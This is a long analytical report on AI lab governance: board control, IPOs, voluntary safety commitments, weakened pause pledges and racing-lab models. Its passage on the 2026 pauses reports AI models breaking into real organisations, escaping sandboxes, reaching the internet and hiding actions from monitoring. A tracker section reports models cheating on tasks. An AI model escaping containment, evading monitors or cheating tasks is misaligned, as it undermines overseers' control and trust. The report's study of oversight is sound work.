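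Sources disagree on whether this was a test of safety. Fortune says the dismissal was reportedly due in part to safety concerns. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the safety and trust explanations overlap.

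Some also argue that such boards have too much power. Fortune compares OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could take political positions that cost its owner, Unilever, a lot of money. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told the magazine that this was "an ill-considered arrangement" because Unilever could not easily remove the people responsible. A board that answers to nobody can also be wrong about safety, although OpenAI's directors turned out to answer to the staff and, through them, to investors.

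### The 2025 restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure that would have left the nonprofit with a large shareholding but no control of the company. It decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and public objections from former employees, academics and others. When the company became a public benefit corporation in October, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's board and received a stake worth about $130 billion at the time, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

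The attorneys general also obtained safety conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On paper this goes further than the law on public benefit corporations, which only requires directors to balance the two. A committee of the nonprofit can also require the company to hold back a model. At first, though, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. It is not clear what part the committee played in OpenAI's pauses of 2026.

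Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now owns a competitor, asked a federal court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and award damages, which reports put at anywhere from $79 billion to $150 billion. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed those claims. The limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he would appeal. SFist reported that an antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft had raised money remained unresolved.

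The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity. Even a timely claim might have failed to undo the restructuring. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that the judge had seemed reluctant to reverse what public officials had negotiated. People who object to a change of structure would do better to take evidence to the attorneys general while they are still negotiating. That worked at least partly in 2025 and cost much less than a trial.

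### The stock-market listings

In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially to go public but did not commit to a date. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, quotes the company as saying that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that Altman later ruled out a 2026 listing as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready to list in 2027. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) says it was meanwhile raising about $30 billion privately. The delay may be prudent, but it is weak evidence that the nonprofit restrains the company, since a firm facing bad publicity also has financial reasons to wait.

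Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, promised that day to take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, whatever the business or political pressure.

Anthropic designed its voting rules to keep outside investors from interfering. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes through one special share, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it. CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* reported in September that the arrangement lasts as long as three of the seven keep a minimum number of shares. If a simple majority of founders can decide and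 only three remain, two people could one day control more than half of the votes in a company worth over $1 trillion.

Once most of the founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board in a single year. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) notes that most large American companies have moved the other way, to annual elections, so that directors respond more to shareholders.

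The trust is less secure against people inside the company. NPR reports that all seven founders, with a majority vote of shareholders, can dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model for extra tests. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

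The 2023 design already allowed a large supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' agreement, but this was hard for outsiders to assess. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a LessWrong post about the company's earlier charter, concluded that Anthropic could not take away the trust's powers at all, and added that this reading "seems crazy". Anyone relying on such a body should read the rules for amending it before the description of its powers.

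Requiring all seven founders to agree is a real obstacle, because a single founder who sided with the trustees could save the trust. The requirement offers less protection when everyone with a large stake in the company agrees and only the trustees object, which is the situation the trust exists for.

### Do mission structures change decisions?

Sceptics can point out that OpenAI's board lost its only open fight with the staff and investors, and that both companies have since changed their structures to raise more capital. Anthropic's trust has never publicly overruled the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, neither of whom made his career in AI safety.

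The nonprofit still controls OpenAI because it was a charity. An ordinary company could have restructured without persuading two attorneys general that the public would not lose out, and they would have had no grounds to demand a committee that can hold back models. Anthropic's legal form also gives its managers legal protection. The company warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its purpose, which makes it hard for them to claim later that they were not told.

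Both arguments are partly right. The restructuring changed because outside officials had legal power over it and used that power before the deal closed. In 2023 the directors acted alone, against people who could leave. A mission structure probably has the most effect when an outside authority can enforce it, or when the chief executive already wants to do what the mission requires and needs protection from shareholders. There is little evidence that it can make an unwilling chief executive and a well-paid staff slow down.

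### What pay rewards

Equity gives employees a direct interest in their company's share price. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, although the distribution must be very uneven. If a delayed model lowered the share price by 3%, an employee with average holdings would lose about $1.3 million on paper. The founders each hold more than $20 billion and have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. That promise weakens their personal motive, but they may still want more to give away.

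Equity can also make people more independent. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, or about $4.4 million on average. Someone with that much money can afford to resign over a principle. People can object more easily when they own shares they can sell than when they are waiting for shares to vest. A lab that wanted candid staff could let shares vest monthly instead of in large annual blocks, so that nobody has to stay silent for ten months to collect the next block.

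No frontier lab has published a pay formula that depends on safety. The nearest example at a large technology firm is Microsoft, which began tying part of its top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity in 2024, after Chinese hackers broke into government email accounts that it hosted. Security work now determines a third of the portion based on individual performance. Under the multitask model of pay, such a bonus could backfire if it depended on a poor measure. A bonus based on the number of resolved incidents, for instance, could discourage people from reporting new ones.

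A lab can use deferred pay without deciding in advance how to measure safety. It could hold back part of its executives' equity for several years and cancel it if they turned out to have concealed a serious risk. British regulators already require banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for years after misconduct.

### What shareholders can do

Ordinary shareholders can propose resolutions at annual meetings, but these rarely pass where founders hold most of the votes. If founders with a share h of the votes oppose a resolution, the fraction of the remaining votes that it needs is more than

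0.5 / (1 − h)

When h is 0.4, a resolution needs over 83% of the other shareholders' votes to pass. At Anthropic h is 0.501, so a resolution would fail even if every other shareholder supported it. At Facebook in 2019, about 68% of the votes cast by outside shareholders favoured an independent chair, but Mark Zuckerberg held most of the votes and remained both chairman and chief executive.

Shareholder proposals can also fail at companies with dispersed ownership. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, proposed that Apple report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Apple has no controlling founder, but the proposal won only about 37.5% of the vote. Support at that level can still embarrass a board into publishing more. Resolutions are most useful for obtaining information, such as a list of the safety measures that can block a launch, and much less useful for dictating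 a training method.

Large private investors have more influence before a company goes public, when it still needs their money. They can make an investment conditional on a board seat, an independent audit or a limit on changing the charter. OpenAI's next funding round is one such opportunity, though investors who believe speed will bring higher returns may use it to ask for fewer constraints.

A listing also makes it much easier for shareholders to sue. In a private public benefit corporation, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares to ask a Delaware court to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit and purpose. In a listed one, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 2% of Anthropic would be $20 billion, so a listing lowers the threshold by a factor of 10,000, to an amount that a small fund or a few employees could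 meet. They would still have to show that the directors had failed to weigh the public benefit at all, or had weighed it in a way that no sensible person could approve. If a court ordered the company to produce minutes of its board meetings, these might be more useful to the shareholders than the verdict.

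## Writing a voluntary commitment and checking that it is kept

Employees, directors and shareholders can press a company harder when it has said publicly what it will do. Such a statement is a voluntary commitment if no law requires the company to make or keep it. AI companies have made many voluntary commitments since 2023 and have weakened some of the most important ones.

### What a promise can do without a penalty

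If several companies sign the same list of commitments, outsiders can compare them item by item. A promise also gives people something to cite. An employee who thinks a launch is premature has a better chance of delaying it if she can quote a rule that the chief executive approved, and a journalist can ask why a company missed its own deadline without arguing that the deadline was reasonable.

A voluntary commitment can also become a model for a law. Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's safety policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California and New York later put the idea into law, in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Legislators could then require something that leading labs were already doing, which is easier to defend than an untried rule.

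None of this makes a company keep a promise that has become expensive to keep. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons after less than seven years. A promise can even do harm if officials put off a law because companies already seem to be acting.

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

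- test models for dangerous abilities
- share information about risks
- protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy)
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the original text. They then searched what each company had published about itself up to December 31, 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

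OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the last to sign, scored 13.3%. The final published version gives the average score as 53.3% in its results and 54% in its abstract, while other versions of the abstract give 52% or 53%.

Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and none met all three indicators. (One passage in the final version gives the average as 22.9%, but with only five companies scoring, and none meeting more than two indicators, the average across all 16 could not exceed 20.8%.) Some of the zeros are weak evidence of poor security, because a firm that mostly uses other companies' models has few weights to protect, and a firm that guards its weights well may prefer not to describe how.

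Other indicators varied widely:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Belong to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk on the list | 2 |
| Empower a trust and safety team | 2 |
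| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best where the promise suited their marketing or required little of them. All 16 met the second indicator simply by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. The commitment to label sound and images had the highest average of the eight commitments, at 92.2%, partly because companies that don't make models for generating sound or images passed automatically. The average was 83.9% among the eight companies that do make them.

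It is hard to tell whether the commitments changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the next eight 44.6%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' business better. If so, the scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway.

The wording also left the scope uncertain. The July 2023 text covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier" and gave GPT-4 as an example. If "current" meant July 2023, the text covered every leading model since then. If it meant the frontier at the time of each release, a company could avoid the commitments by staying just behind its rivals. The September text compared each new model with the company's own best one.

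The companies had said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, so a change of president did not release them. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would continue, for its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

### Why a score for disclosure is not a score for conduct

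One of the 30 indicators was whether a company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, covered its AI systems. Salesforce claimed credit for its programme but did not specify that it covered AI systems, so Wang and colleagues withheld the point.

Salesforce may have been paying for reports of AI flaws all along. If so, adding one sentence to its website would have raised its total from 15 indicators to 16, or from 50% to 53.3%, without changing anything it did. Another company could announce that its programme covers AI, ignore every report it receives, and still keep the point.

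Under this method, a company can also get a point for one good act even if it does something else that works against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Wang and colleagues relied on companies' own publications because each company controls what it publishes, whereas leaks and press reports cover some companies far more than others. But only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a low score is a reason to ask for evidence but does not prove a breach.

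Testing models avoids part of this problem. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that Gray Swan, a safety start-up, launched in December 2026. In 25 scenarios that gave models a chance to cheat on a task, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. Yet two of Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A count of published policies would not reveal such differences. But testing a model cannot show whether its developer screens staff or lets a safety team stop a launch.

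### Seoul and the latest scorecard

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine of them had also signed the White House list. The newcomers included xAI, the French company Mistral, and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

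In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside experts marked evidence that included published policies, test results, past incidents and a questionnaire. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek failed. Z.ai still had not published a safety framework and Mistral had not published a full one, although both had signed the commitments in Seoul.

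These grades depend on the judges' opinions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long urged aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the questionnaire. Mistral complained that the index penalises open models, whose customers can add the safety controls they need.

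Those objections matter less for one of the institute's main findings, because anyone can check it by comparing the companies' old and new policies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds.

### How Anthropic's pledge to pause ended

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. It set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. For example, if a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to protect it better against theft and misuse. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy committed Anthropic to stop or delay training more advanced models if its models' abilities outran its safeguards.

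The policy led Anthropic to introduce the stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. But Mowshowitz adds that the requirements changed somewhat when they were inconvenient. Eight days before that release, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. The policy now provides for a roadmap of safety goals, published risk reports and external review of those reports. It also has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". If the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promises to pause.

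Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wanted the company to be able to respond flexibly rather than bind itself in advance. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent.

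According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also reported that the old policy had not created agreement about how dangerous particular models were. Agreement was especially difficult in biology, where nobody could say with confidence how much a model would help an attacker.

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to releasing a model and can now go ahead whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to restore the pledge.

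The argument about rivals has some force, because in several models of competition between labs, a company that slows down alone loses ground and may do little to reduce the danger. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and won credit for it. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are moving ahead, since a company without rivals would lose little by waiting. The difficulty of measuring risk is a better reason to change the policy, because a threshold can't work if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. That difficulty supports replacing the threshold, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to remove the pause as well.

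Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, which is better than secretly ignoring it. However, it announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect, so people who had relied on the old policy had no chance to object beforehand. Anthropic had published three more versions by May 26, 2026. It posts marked-up comparisons of most versions.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Clauses about rivals had appeared before version 3.0. From October 2024, a footnote in Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its security measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

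In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

Such clauses are sensible in one respect, because if criminals can already get a dangerous ability from one company's model, blocking it in another protects few people. But the clauses also let the least careful company set the standard. If four labs each promise to keep a safeguard unless a competitor releases a comparable model without it, a fifth lab that releases such a model frees all four to drop the safeguard. Each lab also decides for itself whether the rival's model is comparable.

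OpenAI's wording is easier to check than Google DeepMind's because it specifies an event and requires a public notice. Someone who cannot get a rival clause removed from a draft could add the same limits, along with an expiry date. For instance, the safeguard might return after 90 days unless the company publishes new evidence that the rival's model is still available without one.

The more recent support for a pause from Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind is conditional too. The Future of Life Institute notes that every such offer depends on companies in several countries stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. The offers leave open what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge.

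### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

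1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
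4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the administration also did not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and method.

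None of the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* requires anyone to publish an auditor's findings. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, had already reported in August that the White House had reviewed an AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not release it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a company meets the framework's standards.

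Mark Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start, and its text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Accord is a weak restraint, but it commits every signatory to the same four layers, which will make the companies easier to compare.

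It became easier to check on December 3, 2026, when administration officials and the six companies met to set dates. CNA carried the details from a White House statement:

| Deadline | Step | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Agreed |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Agreed |
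| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Committed |
| January 31, 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The wording on the board committee is the weakest, even though the committee is supposed to oversee everything else. The companies also had only four weeks to hire an auditor, which favours firms they already work with. It is unclear how voluntary that deadline was. The White House statement describes an agreement, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the administration's Super Intelligence Force set the date.

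That task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement on October 4, the report is due around February 1, 2027, the day after the companies' last deadline.

### Five tests for a draft promise

These cases suggest five questions to ask about a commitment before a company signs it.

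1. Does it have a measurable trigger? Two strangers with the same facts should agree on whether the duty applies. Wang and colleagues' scorers disagreed on nearly a quarter of their cases, and vague wording was a main cause. (Two people tossing coins would disagree on half.) A drafter can try the same exercise by giving two colleagues ten invented situations and comparing their answers. An observable event, such as giving a model access to the internet, makes a better trigger than an estimate of risk.

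2. Does it have a date? Until December the Accord's signatories could say they were still preparing. If a duty depends on an event, the draft should state how many days the company has to act after it.

3. Does it name a verifier? "An independent auditor" could be a firm that hopes to win more work from the company. A draft should name the body, state what it may inspect, and stop the company from dismissing it over a bad result. It should also settle who publishes the findings.

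4. Must the company give notice before changing it? Technology changes quickly, so a promise that nobody may amend will soon be useless. But 90 days' notice would give employees, customers and officials time to object, and would make it harder to relax a rule just before a launch.

5. Does a breach cost anything? If breaking the promise would earn the company G, and the chance of anyone finding out is q, the threatened cost F deters a company that cares only about money when

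F > G / q

Suppose a company would gain $20 million by skipping a test. If outsiders would discover this a quarter of the time, the penalty must exceed $80 million to deter the company. If a verifier raises the chance of discovery to 80%, a penalty just over $25 million is enough. A good verifier can therefore make a smaller penalty effective. The penalty could be a payment to a fund that the company doesn't control, the loss of executives' bonuses, or a right for customers to cancel their contracts.

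Anthropic's old pledge to pause did comparatively well on the first test, because it tied a consequence to defined levels of capability. It did badly on the last two. The Accord now has dates, but no common verifier and no penalty.

But fewer companies will sign strict terms. The Accord probably attracted six signatures within a day partly because it required so little. The drafter of a first agreement among rivals might accept a mild promise with a firm date for publishing results, then use those results to argue for stricter terms. A single company that wants to earn trust has less reason to settle for mild terms.

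### Rewriting a weak clause

In the Accord's third layer, the companies promise to work with an outside auditor, who will assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This does not define what the company should intend. A company could plan for very weak monitoring and pass. The clause also has no deadline, no named auditor, and no consequence if the auditor finds a fault. A stricter version, with invented numbers, might read:

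> From March 31, 2027, Company X will not give internet access to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its monitoring has passed this test in the previous six months. Auditor Y will stage 200 break-ins by a model on replica computer systems, at times unknown to the company. The monitoring passes if it reports at least 190 of them within an hour. If the monitoring fails, the company will cut off the model's internet access within 24 hours and restore it only after the monitoring passes a new test. Auditor Y will publish every result within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The company will pay Auditor Y for three years in advance and may not end the contract because of a result. The company will publish any change to this clause 90 days before it takes effect, together with Auditor Y's comments. If Auditor Y finds that the company has broken the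 clause, the company will pay $100 million to Fund Z within 30 days.

The number of staged break-ins affects how often weak monitoring passes the test. Monitoring with a true miss rate of 10% would pass less than 1% of the time, while monitoring with a true miss rate of 3% would fail about 4% of the time. If the auditor staged only 20 break-ins and allowed one miss, monitoring with the 10% miss rate would pass 39% of the time.

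The clause still has gaps. A model may behave differently in a replica than in the real world, and monitoring only helps if someone acts on the alarm in time. The company would probably object most to the $100 million. If it refused to pay anything, the rest of the clause would still be worth having, because the public would learn about each failure within a month.

### Checking a promise after a company has made it

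The first step is to save a dated copy of the commitment, since companies revise their web pages. The second is to turn each sentence into a yes-or-no question and send the questions to the company before the deadline. Refusals to answer should be recorded separately from evidence of a breach.

Someone checking the Accord on January 1, 2027 would ask which auditor each company has hired, who chose it, what it may inspect and whether it may publish. A month later they would ask which directors sit on the board committee, whether any of them works for the company, whether they have met, and what the minimum standards are.

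A company can make this easier by answering such questions unprompted. Wang and colleagues praise a web page on which Anthropic lists its commitments and what it has done on each. The page gives only the company's own view, but critics can use it to see which claims to test. Wang and colleagues also suggest a public report six months after any new commitment, which would be late March 2027 for the Accord.

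## Changing course alone or together with competitors

A lab willing to slow down still has to decide whether to go first or wait for its rivals. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work without waiting.

### What the labs stopped in 2026

| Step | What prompted it | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face break-in, and early signs that Astra had critical hacking abilities | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until August 28 for the largest run |
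| Anthropic, August | Probably its own models' break-ins at three organisations | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | Outside testers were scoring a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by December |

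Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* gives the two reasons for OpenAI's August pause. OpenAI also stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters or using tools there that could reach the internet, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* reports that the company then used smaller training runs to gather evidence that the largest one would be safe, and restarted that run on August 28.

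Anthropic described its own pause in an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. On September 28, the Wall Street Journal revealed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed its report.

OpenAI paused frontier training in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that agents had moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the faults, barred internet access during frontier training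 and resumed on October 1. It announced this on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original incident to September 2, but an 11-day pause that ended on October 1 must have begun around September 20, the date in other reports.

OpenAI decided for itself that the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified this.

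There is no public sign that a rival slowed down in response to any of these steps. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days into OpenAI's pause, according to Reuters, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before the pause ended. Both companies had already trained those models, so the launches reveal little about their research during the pause. Other companies reacted to the Hugging Face break-in by cooperating on security. Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that more than 100 organisations joined an alliance, started by Nvidia, to write shared standards for AI agents.

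All four steps were responses to faults or dangers in a company's own systems. A company can check a repair without knowing what its rivals are doing, and it can resume as soon as the repair works. A pause meant to slow the field succeeds only if the most advanced models arrive later everywhere, which depends on the rivals. Outsiders can tell which kind of pause it is from the conditions for ending it. OpenAI's conditions concerned its own containment and monitoring, so these pauses are poor evidence that one lab can slow the field. They do show that a lab can stop its most advanced work at short notice, as any agreement to slow down would require.

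### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan used his model of three racing labs to calculate what happens if one of them slows down for good. All three start with half their computing power in research and a 75% chance of catastrophe. One lab then cuts its research share, and the others choose their best response:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three made the same cut | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
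|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the gain in the first row comes from the restrained lab. Each lab causes a third of the hazard when all three race. If one lab removed nearly all of its third and the others carried on at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 61%. The other four percentage points of the reduction come from the rivals' slower pace. As before, the figures are illustrative.

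When one of three labs drops out of contention, the other two may slow down or speed up. Each one's chance of winning the prize rises from a third to a half, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. But a head start also changes the odds most when two competitors are level, which encourages them to hurry. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth three times the business that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. The better odds from arriving a month earlier are worth 2.5% of a rival's expected payoff before the third lab drops out and 2.25% afterwards, so the rivals slow down. If the prize were worth only half that business, the figure would rise from 0.71% to 0.75%, and they would speed up.

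For a small cut by one of N evenly matched labs, Gan derives an exact condition. The rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

where Π is the value of the prize and B is the value of the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. The limit is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. With only two labs, restraint by one therefore always slows the other a little. In a larger field the prize has to be much more valuable for this to happen. Gan's main scenario is exactly at the limit for three labs, so a small cut there has no effect on the rivals.

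A promise by all three labs to slow down would achieve far more, but in this model the labs would not keep it. At the slow pace that would suit them jointly, a lab that sped up enough to arrive a month earlier would raise its own payoff by 2.75% and add only about 0.08% to the industry's cumulative hazard. A promise is more likely to hold where labs can see and respond to one another's moves, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

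### Publication and audits

If every lab published each capability finding as soon as it made it, the race in Gan's model would disappear without any limit on research. All the labs would work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead. A lab that did more research would bring forward everyone's arrival, including its own, and would face all the resulting danger as well as all the benefit of arriving sooner. It would therefore want the same pace that a common rule would set, an average research share of 0.06%.

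Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that published everything six months late could keep a lead of up to six months over rivals that published at once, raising its chance of winning from 33% to 44% in the main scenario. Labs could also keep some research private. Foreign competitors, which Gan leaves out, would read whatever the labs published. He also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so his model omits the harm that criminals could do with published methods. His result is more useful for explaining why secrecy makes labs hurry than as a policy.

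Publishing audits of safety work would have a different effect, because it would not give competitors any capability findings. This matters for the White House Accord, which has four layers of controls and audits but no limit on speed. Gan finds that such audits can lower the risk but do not reduce what each lab gains from going faster. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs would put all their remaining computing power into research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

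Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If each month of that research produced 25% more knowledge and the labs did not speed up, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. But the labs respond to the extra safety by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

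Labs in this model earn nothing from customers, so they can cut off service to free computing power for research. A real lab could not do this for long, so the 53.6% may be too pessimistic. Gan also did not model how well auditors work. He seems right about the narrower conclusion that a signatory could meet every term of the Accord and still develop new models as fast as before.

### Amodei's three steps

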